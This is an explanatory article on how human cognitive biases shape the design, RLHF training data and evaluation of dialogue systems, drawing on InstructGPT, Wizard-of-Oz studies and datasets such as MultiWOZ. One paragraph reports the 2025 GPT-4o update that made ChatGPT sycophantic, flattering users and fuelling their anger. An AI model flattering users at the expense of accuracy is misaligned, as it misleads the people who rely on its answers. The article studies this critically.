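# Human Cognitive Biases in the Design and Evaluation of Dialogue Systems

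## Where human judgement enters a conversational agent

A dialogue system, or conversational agent, is a program that converses with people in text or speech, such as an assistant that books restaurant tables or a general chatbot like ChatGPT. People decide how the agent should talk, write instructions for collecting example conversations, label the examples, choose between competing answers and score the finished system. All of this takes judgement, and human judgement errs in predictable ways that psychologists call cognitive biases. A bias that many of these people share ends up in the agent's training data or test scores, and hiring more people does not remove it.

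### Plans and instructions

InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI described in 2022, is a good case to follow from plan to release because the company published a lot about the people who trained the models. Such openness is rare. Lambert (2025) counts the collection of human preferences among the most opaque parts of the process in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

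People first have to decide what counts as a good answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. Those words leave a great deal open, and companies now describe a chatbot's intended behaviour at length. OpenAI does so in its *Model Spec* (2025), where it concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the principles. Someone also has to choose a persona, the character and manner that the agent presents to users. In 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit them all, but it still had to pick one. For a booking assistant, this stage consists of writing the program's questions and guessing how callers will answer them.

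Then somebody writes instructions for the people who will produce the data. These may be annotators, who label data or score answers, or hidden operators, who play the machine while a user talks to them (Wizard-of-Oz collection). Such instructions are harder to write than they seem. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from earlier research in which workers must say whether a picture contains a dog. Deciding in the instructions whether a wolf counts, or a dog that is half out of the frame, settles part of the data before any worker sees a picture.

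### Training on human feedback in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human preferences. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, which until then had learned only to predict the next word of internet text.

In the first step, people write example answers. The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and collected example answers to some 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, so it picked up the contractors' habits of phrasing directly.

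In the second step, the model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair records a pairwise preference, meaning which of the two answers the contractor preferred. The team used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher, using the Bradley–Terry model to relate scores to choices. A preferred answer may still be incorrect because, as Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, which may all be wrong too.

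In the third step, the model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from its first-step version, because too much optimisation for the score produces answers that score highly without being good. The reward model replaces the contractors in this step, so whatever swayed their rankings now affects tens of thousands of answers they never saw. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

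RLHF is now one part of a longer process that, as Lambert describes it, also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Models now write most of the example answers for the first step and supply many of the preferences. A model preference costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. But the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still write the test questions and decide the reference answers.

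### Rating and release

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data also carried out its main evaluation. They compared its answers with those of other models and rated each answer from 1 to 7. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. To check whether the model was overfitted to the tastes of these 40 people, the team hired a second group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is decent evidence against overfitting, but it can't reveal a bias that both groups share. If people in general give too much credit to a confident tone, the first group would have trained the model to sound confident, and the second would have favoured its answers for the same reason.

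Deciding whether to release a model is also a judgement. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI had tested the update with standard benchmarks, expert spot checks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small set of real users, which recorded how long they stayed and whether they clicked thumbs up or down. The expert testers had sensed that something was off, and OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give their unease against the quantitative results.

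### What a cognitive bias is

The idea of cognitive bias comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people make hard estimates using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but sometimes cause severe and systematic errors. They compared this to eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which is sensible because distant objects do look blurrier, but in fog the same rule makes everyone overestimate distances. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable shift in judgement that comes from how people process information. It differs from wishful thinking, and it does not go away when people try harder. Several of the errors persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers, and experienced researchers made similar mistakes when they relied on intuition.

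Psychologists have named more than 180 biases, according to a count that Elangovan and colleagues cite. Four bear directly on building dialogue systems.

Anchoring pulls a person's judgement towards a value or text they have already seen. A jacket at €120 looks cheap beside a crossed-out price of €200. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65, although everyone could see that the number was arbitrary.

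Priming is the tendency to reuse words or ideas one has just encountered. If you ask a friend where to "grab" lunch, the reply will often contain "grab" too. Priming is easy to overlook because reusing a word isn't an error. It becomes a problem when a thousand workers reuse the wording of the same sample sentence and a developer mistakes what they write for natural speech.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by rewording something without changing its content. Shoppers may prefer mince labelled "80% lean" to the same mince labelled "20% fat". In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another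 155 people were given the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when told that 400 people would die.

An order effect is a change in judgement caused by the sequence or position in which items appear. A job candidate makes a better impression when interviewed after a weak candidate than after a brilliant one. Position on a screen can have a similar effect, as when people faced with a long list of search results click the first link. In an experiment described in the 1974 article, school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, because the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. The four terms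 therefore overlap, and more than one can apply to a single mistake.

### Why more raters do not cure a bias

Suppose 100 people rate one chatbot answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and its fair score is 60. Their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If their errors are independent and have no common direction, the average rating has a standard error of 20 / √100 = 2 points, so it will usually land within about 4 points of 60. Hiring more raters reduces this random error, and with 10,000 the standard error falls to 0.2 points.

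Now suppose the rating page displays a high reference score that raises every rating by 10 points. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) confirmed this kind of anchoring effect with 77 crowdworkers in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. The average now centres on 70, whether there are 100 raters or 10,000. A larger study makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the shift. The typical total error is the square root of the squared shift plus the squared standard error. For 100 raters that is √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2 points, and it never drops below 10 however many raters are added. The two sources of error are equal at four raters, and beyond that, adding raters reduces only the smaller one.

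Agreement among raters does not reveal a bias they share. If all their scores rise together, the raters remain as consistent as before. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the second group did so 77.3% of the time. These rates suggest a common standard, but they don't show whether it was the right one.

A bias that shifts both scores equally matters less when the aim is to compare two systems, because adding 10 points to each leaves the gap between them unchanged, as long as neither score reaches the top of the scale. The comparison is less reliable when the bias favours one system. If system A always appears first and people tend to prefer whatever they read first, A gains an advantage that adding more raters will not remove. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the display order. Each rater may still favour the first answer, but this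 preference then helps both systems equally often and largely cancels out in the average.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and machine-made preference data as the reverse. This may well be right as a comparison, but it does not mean that human preferences are unbiased. Lambert warns in the same book that people can give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and that length and formatting also sway their choices.

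### Other causes of a skewed result

Cognitive bias is only one reason ratings may lean in some direction. Annotators also differ in values and background, so two of them can disagree about whether a joke about religion is acceptable without either being mistaken. They may also be answering different questions. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. According to the paper, disagreement is mostly random error only where people understand the task alike, hold stable views and use a rating screen that does not distort those views. Comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer probably meet those conditions, but questions about harm or political neutrality often do not.

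Unrepresentative sampling is a problem with who does the judging. InstructGPT's contractors mainly spoke English, more than 96% of the data was in English, and Ouyang and colleagues state that the group did not represent everyone the models would affect. Even if each contractor had judged flawlessly by their own standards, the combined judgements would still have been skewed. Hiring more people from the same pool would not correct this, so an error that persists in a larger sample is not necessarily a cognitive bias.

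Language models also have biases, such as favouring their own answers. These biases are in the program's reasoning and affect human ratings only indirectly, but they affect the ratings directly when a developer uses a model instead of a person to rate answers.

One result can have several of these causes at once. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, giving several answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. Its developers suspected that this came from their own guide, which told the contractors to reward epistemic humility. That is plausible, but the contractors may also have liked cautious answers for their own reasons, the recruiters may have found an unusually cautious group, or the hedged answers may have appeared more often in a favourable position on the screen. Researchers could not tell from the ratings alone which of these causes were at work.

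A randomised comparison can separate these explanations. The developer randomly divides the contractors into two groups, deletes the sentence about humility from one group's guide and changes nothing else. Random assignment spreads tastes, backgrounds and diligence roughly evenly across the groups, so if one group rewards hedging more than the other by a margin too large for random error, the sentence caused the difference. A larger sample reduces random error.

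The disease experiment shows why the second group is necessary. Someone who saw only the first 152 answers would conclude that people prefer certainty when lives are at stake, and someone who saw only the other 155 would conclude the opposite. The share of people choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the groups, about ten times the standard error of the difference.

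Such a test shows that the wording changed the answers, but not which wording produced the right ones. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people a nationality or a set of values. To study those causes, the developer has to recruit different groups and compare them, or ask raters what they took "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks will miss a misreading of the term, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give very consistent ratings of the wrong thing.

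## Designers' assumptions about how people talk to machines

The designer of a restaurant booking assistant has to guess how callers will behave. The designer might call it Sophie, have it open with "Hi there, how's your day going?", make it repeat the date back to the caller but not the time, and have it take "Friday" to mean this coming Friday. In older systems these guesses are written into a script, while in systems built on a large language model they are often written into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. In both cases the same guesses apply to every caller, including those who hate small talk or mean Friday of the following week.

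Transcripts may not show that a designer guessed wrong about how people talk, because people adapt to the machine they are using. If Sophie only understands full dates, callers will learn to give them, and a designer who reads the transcripts may conclude that callers like giving full dates.

### Human conversation as the model

One of the oldest assumptions is that talking to a computer should work like talking to a person. Conversation comes naturally to people, the reasoning goes, so researchers should study how people talk to each other and build as much of that ability as they can into the machine. In *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend* (1988), Jönsson and Dahlbäck agreed that computers should understand ordinary language, but doubted that people would use it in the same way with a machine. People might see no need to be polite to a database, for example.

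To find out before such a system existed, they used Wizard-of-Oz collection, in which 17 people typed questions in Swedish to a hidden operator. Some searched a library database, some asked about university courses, and some bought hi-fi equipment. None of them realized that a person was answering, including one who asked for better loudspeakers that would suit a small room and cost at most 29,400 kronor more than the current pair.

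The dialogues contained 641 utterances, of which 264 opened a new query. Of these, 122 continued the current topic and made sense only in context, as when someone asked about a course and then typed "prerequisites?". But pronouns appeared only 13 times, and there were only two indirect requests (requests phrased as questions, often about ability), both beginning "Can you give me". Researchers had been developing complex methods for interpreting indirect requests, but these users mainly needed a program that could keep track of the topic.

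Jönsson and Dahlbäck called their results preliminary, and they had no comparison group putting the same questions to a human librarian. The hidden operator also wrote in a deliberately mechanical style, which may have made the users terser but is probably not the whole explanation. Jönsson and Dahlbäck review an earlier experiment by Guindon, Shuldberg and Conner in which 32 graduate students wrote rather formally even though the supposed system hardly ever rejected what they typed. The students seem to have adapted their writing to what they expected of the machine.

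### What fluent chatbots changed

Chatbots now handle pronouns, hints and half-sentences easily, which removes much of the technical case against copying human conversation, but people still talk to them differently. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages customers sent to human agents with those sent to chatbots, using a language model to score each message from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but there was no significant difference in how clear or informative they were. These were real service conversations, not a randomised experiment, so part of the difference may come from who contacted which service. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) also cites earlier research which found that users reserve softened requests for other humans.

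Differences between how people write to humans and to chatbots matter when a company trains a chatbot on old conversations between customers and staff. Zhang and Yu trained a model on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested how well it could identify what customers wanted in 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding two rewritten versions of the training messages, one terse and one elaborate, improved accuracy by 2.9% relative to the original model. Training on the terse version alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though terse messages look more like what people send to chatbots. The variety of styles apparently helped, although the mixed training set was also three times as large, which may account for some of the gain.

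Designers who test a chatbot on simulated users can also unintentionally reintroduce the assumption that customers are polite. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), real users were neutral in tone about 95% of the time and polite just under 5%, while users simulated by a language model were always polite. A booking assistant that handles "Good evening, I was hoping you might have a table" well may still fail on "table 4 fri".

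The fluency of language models may make the old assumption harder for designers to resist. In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue that chatting with a language model feels so much like human conversation that it activates misleading ideas about AI. They write about users, but designers also chat with these models and may be misled in the same way.

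### Choices that make a system seem human

Much of what makes a system seem human comes from particular choices of wording and voice. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) catalogues these choices and argues that designers should avoid the unnecessary ones. It is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments.

Designers start with the voice because listeners infer age, personality and much else from a voice alone. Adding "um" and "uh" gives a program time to work out its next step and can make it sound less certain, which is useful when it might be wrong. But Google's Duplex, a system that held telephone conversations, hesitated so convincingly that people believed they were talking to a human. Designers also choose an accent, and most synthetic voices use the local standard, which reinforces the idea that people ought to speak that way.

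A system can also seem human because of what it says about itself. It may say "I", offer opinions, apologise, sympathise or mention a family. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers judged 20–30% of the utterances from nine dialogue systems to be impossible for a machine. Some of these claims come from the training data. One well-known collection gave its speakers personas made of statements such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming", and a model trained on such conversations may well say that it likes swimming. Even a denial can sound human. Abercrombie and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that repeatedly uses "I" while denying that it has a body, and they suggest a rewrite that makes "language models" the subject instead.

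Style and role also make a dialogue system seem more like a person. Pleasantries convey no information but make the system seem sociable. Most assistants play the role of a secretary, and some users respond with abuse that goes well beyond frustration with a faulty tool. Hedging is harder to judge because "I'm not sure, but" warns the user that an answer may be wrong, yet also suggests a person thinking it over. In a medical chatbot, the warning is probably worth including anyway.

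Cognitive bias partly explains how users respond to these choices. Abercrombie and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people make sense of unfamiliar things by starting from their own experience, and correct the picture only as they learn more. For designers, the paper gives more support to a commercial explanation, which is that human-like systems increase engagement and satisfaction. A designer who adds "um" because it keeps callers on the line hasn't made an error of judgment, but a designer who adds it without thinking, because that is how people talk, may have.

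Human-like design doesn't always please users. Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024), in *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces*, note that Google and Amazon both publish detailed instructions for giving a voice application a persona, including its emotional reactions. In their study, 240 regular users of voice assistants judged systems modelled on people or on things. For health questions, users found a "doctor" more enjoyable and likeable than a "health encyclopedia". For finance, a "financial advisor" did no better than a "calculator". When users weren't told what the system was modelled on, they were more willing to adopt the non-human versions. People interviewed for *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) saw conversational agents as tools and questioned the need for a relationship with them, while developers had been adding humour and social talk.

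### Default gender

A designer who names a booking assistant Sophie also gives it a gender. In *Gender Bias in Chatbot Design*, Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues (2020) examined 1,375 chatbots. Jung's *Ethics, Gender, and Metaphor* (2022) reports that 874 of them had at least one gender cue and that about 77% were classified as female. The 77% is presumably a share of those 874, since the others had no cues to classify. That would make about 670 chatbots female, or just under half of the sample.

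The big voice assistants also had mostly female default voices. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) reported that Alexa had only a female-sounding voice, Google Assistant had a female voice by default, and Siri had until recently been female by default in 17 of 21 languages. Apple announced in March 2021 that users would choose a voice during set-up. Jung reproduces a UNESCO table in which Siri's default was male in Arabic, French, Dutch and British English. This variation suggests that someone chose the default for each market.

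These counts fit a social stereotype, but they don't show why designers produced the pattern. Jung notes that people tend to see female agents as warm and male ones as competent, and Samsung briefly described the voices of its assistant Bixby in those terms. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) offers a commercial reason: developers choose female personas to increase affinity, and users prefer chatbots that match the stereotype of their role. It also suggests that a female chatbot appeals to an almost all-male development team, but establishing that would take interviews or experiments with developers. A company that knowingly exploits its customers' stereotypes is making a commercial choice, and people can object to that choice without assuming that anyone made an error of judgement.

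The commercial case for giving assistants a gender may be weaker than it looks. In Jung's study of chatbot profiles, the agent's gender affected only how warm people thought it was, while the character in its description affected their impressions more broadly. Designers can probably make an assistant seem warm by changing its description.

### Evidence about designers themselves

Two biases could explain a good deal of poor design. False consensus means overestimating how many people share one's habits and views. Confirmation bias means seeking and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. A designer who likes brisk answers might assume everyone does, and then test the chatbot only on questions that suit brisk answers.

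The closest evidence on false consensus comes from *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build human-like AI. Nearly all had overlooked what their idea of "human" behaviour might imply about the right way to communicate, and some assumed that non-autistic behaviour is what separates humans from bots. This is a problem for autistic users, who tend to prefer less human-like chatbots, according to earlier studies. The interviews show that participants overlooked a group of users, but did not measure whether they overestimated how many people resemble them.

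Researchers do not yet seem to have tested false consensus directly among chatbot designers. A simple test would be to ask designers how they would phrase a request and what share of users would phrase it the same way, then compare their estimates with real conversations.

Some figures on bias exist for people who write prompts, but not for chatbot designers. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) reports how often biased wording appeared in software developers' coding prompts. Cues to confirmation bias, such as "Am I right?", appeared in 30 prompts, or 0.57%. Cues to overconfidence appeared in 12 and cues to anchoring in six. These low counts are only partly reassuring, because a developer who tests only the cases that should work leaves no sign of that bias in a prompt's wording.

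*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found a kind of fixation in people using a chatbot for search. Their experience with other systems shaped their first prompts and how readily they changed approach. Designers may well show the same fixation when they move from scripts to system prompts, but the study's participants were users. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), a discussion article, covers the chatbots' side of the exchange and describes even that subject as comparatively neglected.

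### What users remember

A designer also has to decide what the agent can treat as understood. Once Sophie has told a caller that the table is at 7.30, the program has recorded the time, and the designer may easily assume that the caller has understood it.

Knutsen, Le Bigot and Ros tested a version of this assumption in *Explicit feedback from users attenuates memory biases in human-system dialogue*. They had 52 French-speaking students telephone what seemed to be an automated restaurant finder but was a hidden experimenter playing recorded prompts. The student and the system took turns asking where a restaurant was, and whichever one had not asked answered with a landmark, such as "It is next to the town hall." The asker then repeated the landmark ("Correct, it is next to the town hall") for half the students and said only "Correct" for the other half. Afterwards the students counted backwards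 in threes for a minute before circling the mentioned landmarks on a map.

| How the asker confirmed the answer | Student's own landmarks recognised | System's landmarks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" only | 145 of 260 (56%) | 95 of 257 (37%) |
| Repeated the landmark | 123 of 258 (48%) | 114 of 256 (45%) |

Overall, the odds of recognising a landmark were 1.62 times higher if the student had introduced it. This is a cognitive bias, and it works against callers' usual aim of learning something from the system. Repetition cut the gap in recognition from 19 percentage points to three, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028).

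However, the gap closed because students who used repetition recognised both more of the system's landmarks and fewer of their own. The totals were almost identical, at 237 and 240, and neither change was significant by itself. If all that matters is whether the caller remembers 7.30, the relevant figures are 37% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Knutsen and colleagues suggest that systems ask users to repeat important information, such as a flight time, but not everything. This is sensible, though the better argument is that repetition exposes misunderstandings. If a caller mishears the time and repeats "half past six", Sophie can correct it. Repetition didn't significantly affect the students' usability ratings, but they were in no hurry, and a caller who is might feel differently. A text message with the booking details might work better, although the experiment did not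 test one. Designers who try out their own system are less likely to notice such misunderstandings, because they already know what it will say.

### Inspection rules for conversational agents

One way to catch a designer's assumptions is to have other people check the system against a list of rules. The best-known list, by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, dates from the 1990s and has ten rules for interfaces in general, such as writing error messages in plain language. In *Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Langevin, Lordon and colleagues (2021) developed a list specifically for conversational agents. They condensed 131 design suggestions from 56 papers into 13 rules and asked nine experts to comment. In response, they changed one rule so that it encouraged smooth dialogue instead of the mirroring of real conversations, which is close to the point that Jönsson and Dahlbäck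 had made three decades earlier. The final list has 11 rules, including that the system should keep track of context and should not falsely claim to be human.

The team then gave some evaluators the new rules and others Nielsen's, and counted how many known problems each group found in two systems. One was an Alexa application for reading and sending workplace messages, and the other was a chatbot that asked hospital emergency patients about their health, housing and work.

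| System and version of the new rules | Evaluators per group | Found with new rules | Found with Nielsen's rules | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa application, first version | 6 | 30 | 23 | 42 |
| Chatbot, first version | 6 | 23 | 29 | 53 |
| Chatbot, revised version | 4 | 35 | 28 | 63 |

The new rules did better than Nielsen's on the voice application but worse on the chatbot, where evaluators using them missed many visual faults. Langevin and colleagues studied the missed faults and revised the rules, which then did better than Nielsen's on the same chatbot. The evaluators were new, but the revised rules had an advantage because that chatbot had been used to develop them. The four people using them also reported more experience with this kind of inspection, rating it 3.75 out of 5 against 2.75 for those using Nielsen's. The list looks useful, but it still needs to be tested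 on a chatbot that wasn't used to develop it.

The evaluators missed some problems that the researchers found only by reviewing the chatbot themselves. For example, the chatbot's questions required an advanced reading level. The evaluators were mostly students, designers and engineers, who would have had no trouble reading them. If a few emergency patients had tested the chatbot, they probably would have noticed the problem.

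## How written instructions shape the conversations collected for training

A company that wants to train a booking assistant needs example conversations before the assistant exists. In Wizard-of-Oz collection, a hidden operator plays the assistant and another person plays the customer. Both work from written instructions and tend to borrow from what they have read. The instructions are meant to influence them, but can also leave unintended patterns in the data, such as a word that the instructions' writer favors. Hansen and Søgaard (2021) named this problem guideline bias in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*.

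### One word in a film dataset

Their clearest case is CCPE-M, a 2019 collection of conversations about films. Hidden operators typed questions about users' tastes, a synthetic voice read them out, and the users answered aloud. The operators had trained on guidelines of 324 words, 20 of which were forms of "like", and more than half of the sentences contained one. The operators used "like" in their first turn in 72% of the dialogues, and when they did, 58% of the users also used it in their first reply.

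These figures alone don't prove that the guidelines were responsible, because "like" is the obvious word for the subject. The operators might have used it nearly as often without guidelines, and Hansen and Søgaard do not report how often users said "like" to an operator who had not said it. In their sample of film discussions from Reddit, the verb appeared in only 15 of 211 sentences. But the titles of those discussions referred to a "favorite" genre or a movie "that you love", so the Reddit users may have picked up that wording instead.

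To test the cause, the researchers collected 120 responses from crowdworkers, who each imagined being asked about films and answered in a sentence. The description they read used "like" for 40 responses, "love" for 40 and "prefer" for 40. In each group, workers were significantly more likely to use the verb from their description. This is good evidence for the last step in the chain, where users reuse the verb in an operator's question. The experiment did not test whether guidelines affect operators in the same way. They probably do, although an operator who read the guidelines during training has had longer to forget the wording.

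### How much the word mattered to a classifier

A skewed vocabulary matters if a program trained on it fails with people who talk differently. Hansen and Søgaard trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify whether a user's sentence expressed a preference for a film, a genre, a person or something else, or no preference. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed preferences and false alarms. Then they replaced the verb "like" throughout the test sentences (219 times) and scored BERT again. They also tested it on the Reddit sentences.

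Finally, they repeated the tests with a version of BERT trained on more varied language. They had replaced about a fifth of the "likes" in its training data with six other expressions, such as "cherish" and "get a kick out of". None of these were among the replacements in the test sentences.

| Test data | F1, original training data | F1, varied training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original test sentences | 79.1 | 78.7 |
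| "like" replaced by "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| by "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| by "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| by "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Reddit sentences | 65.9 | 67.5 |

Changing "like" to "love" lowered BERT's score by only a quarter of a point, so BERT did not depend on the exact word. The biggest drop, 5.3 points, came from a phrase that few people would use about *Terminator 2*. Training on more varied expressions recovered 4.5 of those points, so BERT's difficulty with unfamiliar phrases came largely from the narrow range of expressions in the training data.

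The Reddit result is harder to interpret. BERT scored 13.2 points lower there than on the original test, and varied training recovered only 1.6 points, or about 12% of the gap. In a test of 211 sentences, that is three or four sentences. Hansen and Søgaard reasonably conclude that guideline bias explains part of the drop, but the part they measured is small. The true share could be larger, because most of the "likes" stayed in the training data and the guidelines may have influenced more than one verb. But Reddit comments are written, not spoken, and 56% of the sentences expressed a preference for a film or series, compared with 30% in the original test. These differences would have lowered BERT's score even if the word "like" had never appeared in the guidelines.

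A cleaner estimate would need new conversations. Researchers could randomly assign each operator one of two guidelines that differ only in the verb. They could then train a classifier on each set of conversations and test both classifiers on the same outside data.

### The order of instructions

Instructions can also influence the order in which people bring things up. *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) collected 13,215 conversations in which people ordered pizza, booked film tickets and ran similar errands. For film tickets, some operators' guidelines listed the film, then the city, then the theatre, and others listed them in reverse. Hansen and Søgaard examined about 900 conversations that mentioned all three.

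| What came first in the conversation | Guideline listing film, city, theatre | Guideline listing theatre, city, film |
|---|---|---|
| Film before city | 75% | 57% |
| Film before theatre | 88% | 86% |
| City before theatre | 90% | 92% |

Reversing the list changed how often the film came before the city by 18 points, roughly six times the standard error if the conversations were split about evenly between the guidelines. But the theatre came late under both guidelines, even when it topped the operator's list, which makes sense because the name of a cinema chain is little use until you know the town. Hansen and Søgaard write that the guidelines clearly influenced the structure of the conversations, but this is true for only one of the three pairs of items.

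The users' own instructions may have hidden some of the effect. The sample instructions that Byrne and colleagues published tell users to think of a film first and then choose a city, and they stayed on the screen throughout the conversation. If both groups saw these instructions, users would have tended to name the film early whatever the operator's list looked like.

Researchers need recordings of ordinary callers to learn what order people choose when they have read no instructions, since neither guideline shows this. *The influence of written task descriptions in Wizard of Oz experiments* (Brøseth, 2006) compared 192 Wizard-of-Oz enquiries about buses in Trondheim with 106 calls to the city's telephone enquiry service, where a person answered. Nearly all the experiment's task sheets gave the place of departure, then the destination, then the time. When participants mentioned the place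 of departure in their opening turn, they gave it first 72% of the time. In the real calls, it came first only 42% of the time and came second slightly more often.

The task sheets also seem to have kept some requests out of the data. Bus numbers were the third most common kind of information in the real callers' opening turns, but none of the sheets mentioned them and no participant in the experiment opened with one. The participants did know about bus numbers, because they came up three times in later turns, as when somebody disliked an answer and asked about the number four instead.

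Part of the difference may be due to the participants, who were students and university staff, or to their belief that they were talking to a machine. Participants who could ask whatever they wanted still followed the order on the sheets, but they had already made two calls from written tasks. Even so, Brøseth gives a good reason to doubt a 1985 finding by Richards and Underwood, who reported that people asked about trains in a very regular order and suggested using this to improve speech recognition. Their participants had also read task descriptions, so the recogniser might have ended up tuned to the order of a task sheet.

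### Scripts for thousands of conversations

Most large collections of booking dialogues use task sheets that a computer has filled in. The best known is MultiWOZ, for which Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 written dialogues between imaginary tourists and clerks in Cambridge. For each sheet, a program inserted random values from a database, such as a type of food and a part of town, into ready-made sentences. Sometimes it picked a combination that did not exist and supplied an alternative for the user to request next.

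Templates are popular because they produce many tasks with little writing. *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a similar dataset, used 80 templates to generate 5,600 tasks. Each task went to two pairs of workers, which produced 11,200 dialogues.

*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) describes two ways written instructions can distort the conversations collected. Scripting limits what people try to do. In MultiWOZ, a hotel search can't take more than two attempts, and users always finish one booking before starting the next, so nobody changes restaurant after looking at the train times. Priming affects the words people use. One user, whose instructions said "The restaurant should serve chinese food and should be in the south", asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". Without those instructions, a user would more likely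 type "Chinese restaurant".

Both problems reduce ecological validity, which is how well a study's findings carry over to natural situations, such as a conversation with someone who actually wants dinner. A booking assistant can do very well on MultiWOZ and still struggle with a customer who changes their mind three times, and a test set made from the same templates won't reveal the problem.

It also matters who receives the instructions. De Vries and colleagues discuss a well-known collection of questions about photographs, whose creators presented it partly as a step towards helping blind people but asked sighted crowdworkers to "stump this smart robot". When another team gathered questions from blind people, nearly all began with "what", and 21% required reading text in the picture. The programs of the time did badly on these questions. The two collections differed in both their instructions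 and their participants, and the blind photographers' pictures were often poor, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from asking people to stump a robot.

### Replacing templates with vague descriptions

Frommherz and Zarcone, in *Crowdsourcing Ecologically-Valid Dialogue Data for German*, tried to keep the low cost of crowdsourcing while giving participants less wording to copy. They wrote ten scenarios by hand that hinted at what the user wanted. In one, the user has spent several holidays in Brittany with a girlfriend, loved the local baguettes and red wine, and wants to take her out tonight. Benno the dachshund should be allowed to come, and the evening shouldn't be too expensive, though the restaurant needn't be the cheapest. Participants have to infer a request for a table for two at a mid-priced French restaurant that accepts dogs, although the German text never uses the words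 for "French" or "dog".

The team collected the CROWDSS dataset, which contains 113 dialogues from 57 crowdworkers. Workers added one turn at a time to conversations that other people had started, as in MultiWOZ. For comparison, the team drew 113 restaurant dialogues of similar length from MultiWOZ and measured how closely users in each set had followed their scenarios.

| Measure | MultiWOZ sample | CROWDSS |
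|---|---|---|
| Users' requirements that the scenario had specified | 95% | 75% |
| Changed requirements for which the scenario had given both versions | 43 of 43 | 4 of 31 |
| Dialogues with requirements in the scenario's order | 46 of 113 | 5 of 113 |
| Scenario's content words that users repeated | 51% | 15% |
| Users' wordings of requirements that matched the scenario exactly | 85% | 15% |

The first three rows measure scripting and the last two measure priming. Whenever a MultiWOZ user changed their mind, such as by asking for Indian food after failing to find an international restaurant, the scenario had supplied the new request, whereas CROWDSS users nearly always thought of their own.

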